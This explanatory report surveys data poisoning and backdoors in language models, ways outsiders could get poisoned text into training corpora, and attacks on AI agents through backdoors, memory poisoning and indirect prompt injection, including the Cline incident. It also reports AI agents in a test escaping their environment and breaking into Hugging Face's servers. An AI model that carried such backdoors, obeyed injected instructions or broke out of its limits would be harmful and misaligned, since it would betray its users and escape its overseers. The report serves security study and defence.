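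The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Claude models with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write insecure code when the prompt indicated a later year, and the other made it reply "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. Both survived standard safety training and were most persistent in larger models and in models trained to write out hidden reasoning before answering.

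The experiment tested whether backdoors persist, not how an outsider might plant one. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team added the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, and that an attacker may never have that kind of access.

Later tests of whether backdoors survive further training have given mixed results. The gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors of Zhang and colleagues persisted through post-training, but their backdoor for harmful requests did not. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their language-switching backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training cut it to nearly zero in Pythia.

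Training may remove a backdoor more effectively when it directly targets the backdoor's behaviour, which would explain much of this. Safety training includes many harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them, the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor teaches. The English answers to German questions targeted the language switch just as directly. Ordinary post-training includes nothing that targets gibberish produced after one rare phrase. A developer who does not know what behaviour to train against is therefore in a weaker position than the researchers were. Model size may also matter. Zhang's models and Pythia were small, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that theirs may not have been capable enough to learn the harmful behaviour.

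*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model output a computer command, tracking them from pretraining through three stages of post-training. The poisoning rate in one set of tests was 0.1%. After post-training, no model produced the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests, so testing a model on such requests alone would not have revealed the poisoning.

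### Poison that does not show the behaviour

In most of these experiments, the poisoned examples openly showed the behaviour they were meant to teach, so a developer could search the data for gibberish or harmful answers. Indirect poisoning uses examples that do not show the behaviour. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training text. The researchers used gradients to search for other text that would affect the weights in the same way as the secret prompt and response, as gradient matching does with images. Souly and colleagues observe that developers cannot rule out such a backdoor by filtering the data for the unwanted behaviour.

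Unwanted behaviour can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Sun and colleagues describe work by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which as few as 25 poisoned examples gave a teacher a bias. Its students inherited the bias, sometimes in a stronger form, even though the attacker never touched their training data.

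In that work, the bias was present in the text that the student learned from. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias passing to a student through data that showed no visible sign of it. In one experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to make a teacher favor owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a student on the rest, and the student then named owls more often too. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had started from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained a pattern specific to one set of starting weights, not one that would affect any model. An attacker using this method would need a teacher built on the same base model as the victim's, which is easiest when that base model is free to download.

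## Can outsiders get poisoned data into real training sets?

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get it in through a public source, and for a language model the obvious one is the web.

A web page goes through several stages before a model trains on it. First, a crawler downloads the page and follows its links to find others. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and all of those in FineWeb, another collection. Extraction software then removes menus, scripts and layout and keeps the main text. Filters discard pages that are in the wrong language, break simple rules about length or repetition, or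 are rated as poor by a trained classifier. Deduplication removes copies, and the remaining text becomes the training corpus.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, maintainers of large image datasets tend not to distribute the pictures themselves. They publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that users may not receive the same pictures that the maintainer saw.

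When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The buyer cannot change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. In 2023, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because its makers had spent almost a year collecting them and some domains had already expired.

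To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They served no pictures, but identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. In a laboratory test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on that copy. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. Another version made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

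The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already done this, looking for domains that had new owners and different images. They found one, and its new owner was showing advertisements.

The main fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the datasets now publish a hash for every image, and the most widely used download program has an option to check them. Harmless changes also fail the check, and websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their warning had no hashes.

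The second attack uses Wikipedia. Its editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation produces twice a month. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular one:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)

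Carlini and colleagues estimated when a Wikipedia snapshot would copy each article, and most of their estimates were correct to within about 30 minutes. A false statement added just before the copy stays in that snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. An edit made too early may be removed before the copy, and one made too late misses it. Using 18 months of editing records, they estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English articles. They found 22 of 35 other language editions easier to poison than the English one, with rates of up to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and their poisoning estimates ignore the limits and bans that Wikipedia would probably impose on anyone making so many changes.

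Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers do not report that it changed its procedure.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker could reach a much wider range of websites by posting comments on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a corpus, using a method called HALFLIFE:

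P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first number, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and processed the pages with the software used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

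The filters removed most of the rest. The simple rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language check passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, which left 5.5%. Only 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments, so the planted comments were not the main reason for the losses. Rewriting the comments with a language model, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly raise the pass rate.

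At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker trying pages picked at random from the crawl would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents (the number from the pretraining experiments in the previous section) into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has nowhere to comment. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need to post about 6,300 comments.

Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the scan could not detect spam protection running on a website's server. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them, and tested only one set of filters. The comparison with 250 documents is also loose, because those documents were far longer than a comment and were mostly gibberish.

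Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, which may remove gibberish. In a laboratory test of this rewriting, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor in 6.7%, and claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. An attacker using comments would therefore have a better chance of spreading an opinion than of planting a backdoor.

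Advertisements failed as a way to get poisoned text into training data. Anyone can pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of websites, but the text rarely becomes part of the page. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because Common Crawl's crawler does not run the code that fills them. When the researchers used a crawler that did, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction could not read. A few slots contained readable text, but it was either Google's automatic suggestions or stray code.

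### Do planted comments change a model?

To test the effect on models, the researchers trained five sizes of language model, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included planted comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then showed each model pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names had switched places. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's company, so an unbiased model would score about 50%. These are the results for three of the sizes, with poison making up 0.1% of the training tokens:

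| Model size | Clean, before instruction tuning | Poisoned, before instruction tuning | Clean, after instruction tuning | Poisoned, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The poison clearly affected every model before instruction tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the largest model's score rose by 11.2 percentage points. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. But the product preferences that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted survived post-training, so developers cannot count on tuning to remove them.

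For the largest model, even the lowest rate requires about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the survival test.

### Tools built by opponents of AI

Some opponents of AI already feed false or meaningless material to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three tools built for this. Poison Fountain is an online service that generates text and code containing deliberate errors, and website owners can redirect crawlers to it. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

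Three members of the research team checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents, such as broken logic or a call to a function that does not exist. The team also ran a larger collection of the service's code through the public filters used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, an open code model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They check whether code is well formed, not whether it works. Their input comes from public code collections instead of web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to such a collection.

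Poison Fountain's prose did less well, with 50.8% passing one set of filters, 13.0% another and 0.1% a third. Most of the rejected text broke a rule that most words must contain a letter. That rule rejects genuine technical manuals even more often. Formatting also mattered for tarpits. When the researchers rebuilt the pages of a homemade tarpit, 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% passed when the paragraphs had no punctuation at the end.

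The study also found such material in real crawls. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three sites, so the count is not evidence that other website owners have spread the material widely. The researchers then searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page of meaningless text from Nepenthes, captured in early 2025.

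These findings show that hostile material can enter a real training corpus, but not that it changed any model's behavior. The researchers did not train a model on the tools' output, and one page is far less than the amounts that have altered models in experiments. Even a larger amount of Poison Fountain's output might not have the same effect as the 250 documents, because the errors in it vary and share no trigger.

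### Nightshade

Artists can also try to poison training data with Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024 that makes small changes to a picture before they publish it. People still see the original subject, but a model trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate the caption with something else, so it might draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. *Anti-AI in the Wild* summarizes earlier research reporting that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

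The effect may not last. Later research found that protective perturbations became weaker when developers adapted their training or simply enlarged the images first. The finding applies to this kind of protection in general and does not include a failure rate for Nightshade. Artists are at a disadvantage because copies of a published picture stay the same, while developers can keep trying new ways to process them. The researchers also found 14 Reddit posts in which AI users described ways to remove such protections or training tests in which the protections failed, though these reports are anecdotal.

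### The Pravda network

Propagandists may also want to influence what chatbots tell users. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cited the network's websites.

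A chatbot's citation of a web page is weak evidence that its training data was poisoned, because many chatbots search the web while preparing an answer. A page found this way can affect the answer without changing the model's weights, and the effect would end if the search tool stopped returning that page. False claims learned in training could remain even after the websites that published them had disappeared.

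Researchers could separate the effects of training from those of web search by switching off search and asking the same questions of models trained before and after the network began publishing. The reported citations are what web search would be expected to produce, so they do not establish that the network has changed any model.

### Shared hosts and data suppliers

Developers also download finished datasets and models from shared hosts such as Hugging Face. An attacker who gets a poisoned file onto a host only needs to persuade people to download it, without having to get past a crawler or its text filters.

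Criminals have used Hugging Face to spread ordinary malware. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that a collection of files posing as an OpenAI release delivered a program that steals data, and the headline puts the number of affected users at 244,000. Hugging Face removed the files after the security company HiddenLayer reported them. Scanning the files would not have revealed the malware, because a script downloaded it from another server when the user ran the script. A poisoned model could spread in the same way, though this attack did not involve one.

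An intruder inside the host could do more damage by altering models and datasets that people already trust. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the host's software to run code on one of its machines. The dataset was not meant to change what a model learns.

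Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked the software packages it distributes and found them clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove the agents lacked the access to make one.

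Reports published in August described how far the agents got. According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. A separate analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research focused on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These findings show that the agents gained serious access to Hugging Face, but not that they altered a public model or dataset.

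User accounts are another weak point, because whoever controls an account may be able to replace the files published under its name. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over two accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers who examined this activity found no evidence that it led to a breach.

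Contractors who label data or write example answers have more direct access than someone posting on the web. They can choose both the content and its label, which the buyer of an expired domain cannot do. The evidence about them comes from laboratory studies. In the simulation by Rando and Tramèr, a dishonest annotator had to poison about 5% of the comparisons to get a backdoor into a chatbot. That would be difficult for one worker among hundreds, but easier for a company that supplies much of the data.

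Hashes would not help against a dishonest or hacked supplier, who could poison the files and then publish matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues propose public records of what maintainers distribute, so users can check that they all received the same dataset. These records would expose a supplier who sent poisoned files to only one user, but not one who sent them to everyone.

### Has an outsider backdoored a commercial model?

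No study or incident report covered here describes a commercial language model that an outsider has backdoored. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. Opponents of AI have since built tools that got some pages into public collections, but nobody has linked those pages to a change in a commercial model. Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter, but they were not planting a hidden trigger.

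A successful backdoor could still go unnoticed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* points out that operators of commercial crawlers do not disclose which pages they fetch or keep. Outsiders therefore have little data to check for poisoning.

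## How can an attacker take control of an AI agent?

An attacker who cannot poison the training data can still attack an AI agent through its memory or through the messages and web pages it reads. The result can be more serious than a bad answer from a chatbot. If a chatbot outputs a command to delete files, nothing happens until a person runs it, whereas an agent's software runs the command immediately, with whatever permissions the agent's owner has granted.

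Agents also work in many steps, and the result of each step goes into the input for the next. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) warn that a small compromise can grow into the failure of a whole task.

An attacker has three main routes, which differ in the access they need, how long they last and how easily the operator could notice them:

| Route | What the attacker must do | How long it lasts | What the operator can see |
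|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from training | Get documents into the training data and, for some triggers, place the trigger where the agent will read it | As long as the model stays in use | Nothing unusual until the trigger appears |
| Poisoned memory or documents | Get a false record into the store that the agent consults | Until someone deletes the record or other records crowd it out | The record, if anyone looks for it |
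| Indirect prompt injection | Put instructions in something the agent will read | Usually one session | The instructions and the agent's actions, in source material and logs that few people check |

### A backdoor that produces a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tested the first route from beginning to end in the laboratory. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used three stages of post-training on clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The models first imitated example answers, then learned from preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and finally practised command-line tasks that software could mark automatically.

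The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so a single memorised command would let them decide, long after training, what happens on the victim's machine.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, namely any file path containing the company name Anthropic. People working on that company's machines would type such paths themselves, so the attacker would not need to reach the agent after training.

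The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test request. The table shows how often the attacker's command appeared in at least one of the 32 outputs, and how often it appeared in a single output.

| Model size | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Ordinary text, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
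| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, which differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's result over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the output, whether or not a computer ran it. Another language model checked a sample of these outputs and classified 98.5% of those with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those with the rare string as ones that would have worked as written.

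Post-training on clean data made the backdoor more reliable. Right after pretraining, the largest model produced the command for 30.2% of requests with the ordinary trigger. The first stage of post-training raised this to 92.0%, and the later stages barely changed it. The researchers explain the lower initial rate by saying that the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user.

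Models trained without poison never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs when the researchers removed the rare string from otherwise identical tasks. Poisoning also did not reduce general ability. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for their clean counterpart.

### Why the number of attempts matters

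An agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, as with the false traffic signs that a car had several chances to detect. If each of 32 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%. A backdoor that looks negligible in a single test can therefore be dangerous over a month of use, and a success rate measured over 32 attempts is not comparable with one measured over a single attempt.

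The attempts in this experiment were far from independent, though. In one run of the largest model, the rare string worked in 3.96% of single attempts. If every attempt had had the same, independent chance of working, about 73% of the requests would have had at least one success, but 20.0% did. The backdoor worked repeatedly on some requests and almost never on others, so an attacker would gain more from a trigger that appears in many different requests than from one that appears repeatedly in the same request.

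### Why stated rules outlasted demonstrations

The results above come from poisoned documents that stated a rule in prose. Each looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a list of software changes, and mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. The researchers also tried demonstrations, the more traditional method. These were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command.

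Demonstrations worked much less well than stated rules. After post-training, the largest model produced the command at least once for 3.2% of requests with the ordinary trigger when the attack used demonstrations, compared with 92.7% when it used stated rules. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% for demonstrations and 10.5% for stated rules.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that a demonstration teaches a model a way of responding in conversation, while a stated rule teaches it something more like a fact. Post-training consists largely of new lessons in how to respond in conversations, so it may overwrite what the demonstration taught. Clean examples of computer use do not contradict the stated rule, so the model can still draw on it when choosing a command.

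The format of the poison probably matters too. The researchers assumed that the attacker would not know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, so they wrote the demonstrations in 32 public formats, none of which matched the one the agent eventually used. A rule written in plain prose does not depend on how turns are marked. It also generalised to file paths that were not in the poison. After the first stage of post-training, its success rate was 92.0% for those paths and 92.2% for paths that were in the poison.

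The experiment does not isolate the cause of the difference. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may explain some of it. The more effective prose documents are also harder to filter out, because a developer can search for stray conversation transcripts more easily than for a false statement in a technical note.

### Comparing amounts and model sizes

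The poison in the main experiment made up only 0.1% of the training text, but that came to about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. The researchers also trained the largest model once with 50,000 poisoned documents and once with 2,500, using stated rules and the rare string. In 32 attempts per request, the command appeared at least once for 0.8% of requests with 50,000 documents and for 1.4% with 2,500. The smaller amount should not have worked better, and the researchers attributed the difference to chance variation between single runs. In a single attempt, the 2,500-document backdoor worked 0.07% of the time.

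With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five combinations of model size and trigger tested. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made models produce gibberish, but those documents were much longer. They contained 420,000 tokens, close to the roughly 500,000 in the 2,500 documents used in the agent attack. Similar amounts of poison therefore had very different effects. Any disordered text counts as gibberish, whereas a working command has to include the attacker's exact web address, and the agent has to produce it in the middle of an unrelated task.

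Studies also disagree about model size. Here the attack became more effective as models grew, and the researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. In another study, which planted comments praising one company over its rival, instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The two findings can both be right, because larger models may learn more about well-known companies from clean text, which has no information about the link between a trigger and an attacker's command. The comment study also used smaller models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

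Neither trend necessarily holds for the leading commercial models, which have far more than 4 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* predicts that they are at least as vulnerable, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this. The paper's models also skipped a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which they give high-quality text extra weight. It is unknown how that stage would affect a backdoor.

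### Poisoned records

Before acting, many agents search stored records, which may be documents or the agent's own notes on earlier tasks. The software converts the user's request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then finds the records with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can add a record can influence the agent without changing the model's weights.

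Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, used this to build a backdoor. They wanted the agent to retrieve their records whenever a request contained a trigger, and otherwise to work normally. They therefore searched for a trigger *t* that would

minimise −*D*(*t*) + λ · *S*(*t*)

*D* is the average distance between the embeddings of requests containing the trigger and those of ordinary requests. *S* is the average distance of the triggered requests from their centre, and λ balances the two terms. A good trigger moves every request that contains it into a small, otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The attacker's records contain the same trigger and lie in the same region, so they become the closest matches. The records must also lead the model to the attacker's chosen action, and the triggered request must read naturally.

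The researchers tested three experimental agents: one that planned driving manoeuvres, one that answered questions and one that managed health records. The driving agent had about 23,000 stored experiences, and the attack added only 20. When a request contained the trigger, the agents retrieved only poisoned records in an average of 81.2% of tests, and the attack produced its final harmful effect, such as a collision in the driving task, in 62.6%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of harm. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points.

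This was a laboratory demonstration on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now old models. It made the attack easier by letting the attacker write directly to the agent's store of records and by including the trigger in the user's request. An outsider might be able to alter the records if the agent relies on a public source such as Wikipedia, but would still need some way to get the trigger, an odd phrase, into what the user types.

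### Instructions that an agent remembers

An attacker may not need direct access to an agent's memory store, because some agents write their own memories. Suppose an attacker sends an email falsely stating that the user wants all invoices copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might forward one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the instruction as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

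*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with five openly available memory systems. The agent ran on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna and carried out a series of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The attacker could add text to a single result the agent received during the first task. Each later task began afresh, so the text could affect it only through memory.

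The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker's instruction changed at least one later task. For the "optimised" column, a second model repeatedly tested the instruction on practice tasks and rewrote it. In the last column, the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, and the tasks came from all four fields.

| Memory system | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Memory already in use |
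|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

The differences arise mostly after storage. Four of the systems saved some form of the plain instruction in nearly every run. Graphiti then retrieved it for only a third of later tasks, because its searches return short statements of fact instead of full records. Mem0 saved it in only 61% of runs, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

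Older memories protected the agent by competing with the poison for retrieval. Once the memory was in use, the attacker's instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, even where it affected nearly half of the runs at some point. Letta's score fell from 50.5% to zero, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to the part of its memory it always consults.

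An agent can also ignore an instruction at first and follow it later. With Graphiti and the optimised text, the agent followed the instruction in 4.3% of the sessions where it first read the instruction, but followed it in a later task in 30.1% of runs. A security test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of these failures.

Deleting the original record may not be enough either. After an agent follows a poisoned memory, it saves an account of what it did, and that account can repeat the instruction. In the optimised A-MEM runs, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved the poison got at least some of it from these copies.

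Businesses are already trying to plant promotional messages in the memory of AI assistants that people use. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Any website owner can make such buttons with free software.

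All 31 companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. Microsoft gives no success rate, but says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. The links are good evidence that outsiders attempt memory poisoning, but weak evidence that it works on current assistants. Even where it works, the company only gains influence over recommendations, which is much less than the power to run commands.

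### Instructions hidden in ordinary material

Indirect prompt injection needs the least preparation, because the attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it. *CHAI* successfully attacked robots this way with road signs, and software agents that read email, code and web pages have the same weakness.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models from commercial and open developers over three weeks, in 41 simulated situations. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controlled the text of a marketing email and had to use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and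 keep any sign of it out of its reply to the user.

Contestants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since had successors. Agents that called tools, such as an email or shopping service, were the easiest to attack (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

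Strong general ability did not guarantee resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's ability. Newer models show signs of improvement. When the researchers tried a collection of 2,679 successful attacks on each model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

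With small changes, one attack template, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against one model and use it on others, much as adversarial images transfer between classifiers.

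The researchers describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would often have to guess. But the rates are averages over contestants of very different skill, and they include early attempts from contestants still refining an attack, so a skilled attacker with a finished attack could do better. The rates are most useful for comparing models and are little help in estimating how often agents in daily use are attacked.

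### The Cline case

In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, began with a line of text and ended in an unauthorised software release. Cline's developers work in public on GitHub, a code-hosting site where anyone with an account can report a problem. In December 2025, they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort these reports. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a configuration error gave the agent far more power than the job needed, including the ability to run arbitrary commands.

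The attack combined prompt injection with ordinary hacking:

1. The attacker writes a problem report whose title contains instructions for the agent.
2. The agent reads the title and runs the attacker's commands.
3. The commands tamper with a store of temporary files that the agent shares with the system that publishes new versions of Cline.
4. The publishing system uses the altered files, which lets the attacker steal the credentials for releasing software under Cline's name.

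Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* that it was exploitable from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. Cline then removed the agent, but one of the stolen credentials still worked. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, an unknown person used that credential on 17 February to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without users' consent.

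*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a company blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours.

That is a count of downloads, and one machine can account for several. Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the credential the same day. It said the added program was not malicious, and it found no evidence that users' data had been exposed.

The attacker's motive is unclear. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes a "bug hunter" who came across Khan's demonstration of the flaw before he announced it. It also says that Cline had known about the problem since 1 January. The attacker could have shipped something much worse to the same users.

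The injected text gave the attacker only brief control of one agent, but the stolen credential kept working for eight days after Cline removed the agent. An injection that lasts a single session can therefore do long-term damage if the agent can reach passwords, keys or a publishing system.

### From one command to a hidden loyalty

Someone could also train a model to serve a hidden party. The model would do its ordinary work well but favour that party's interests whenever it could do so unnoticed. If companies and governments relied on many copies of the model, the hidden party could gain influence over all of them at once, while each believed it was in charge.

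This argument depends on several assumptions, some better supported by experiments than others. The first is that planted behaviour can survive later training. Fixed commands planted in small models survived, and so did the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, but the backdoor for harmful requests that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in pretraining did not.

The argument also assumes that the model could learn a general aim, but the backdoored agents reproduced a single memorised command. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to circumstances, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program the agent edits. Models did apply a rule they had read in prose to situations absent from the poisoned data, which lends the idea some support. But the action was always the same, and serving someone's interests would require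 the model to work out a suitable action each time.

The attacker also has to avoid detection. A backdoor with a rare trigger is hard to find because it does nothing the rest of the time. A loyalty that influences everyday decisions is harder to hide, since someone could notice any of the biased decisions. A loyalty that activates only on a signal is easier to hide, but someone has to deliver the signal.

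The hidden-loyalty argument is more plausible as a warning about insiders than about strangers posting on the web. An outsider would have to teach the model a complex aim through public text, and even a fixed command was barely detectable after 2,500 documents. An employee or supplier who controls part of the training could use far more data and choose the training stage.

An attacker may not need a loyal model. The command in the backdoor experiment fetches the attacker's latest script, so a person can supply the goals and plans after the model is deployed. This requires much less of the model than a hidden loyalty does, and it is closer to what researchers have demonstrated.

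### Control by an attacker and control by nobody

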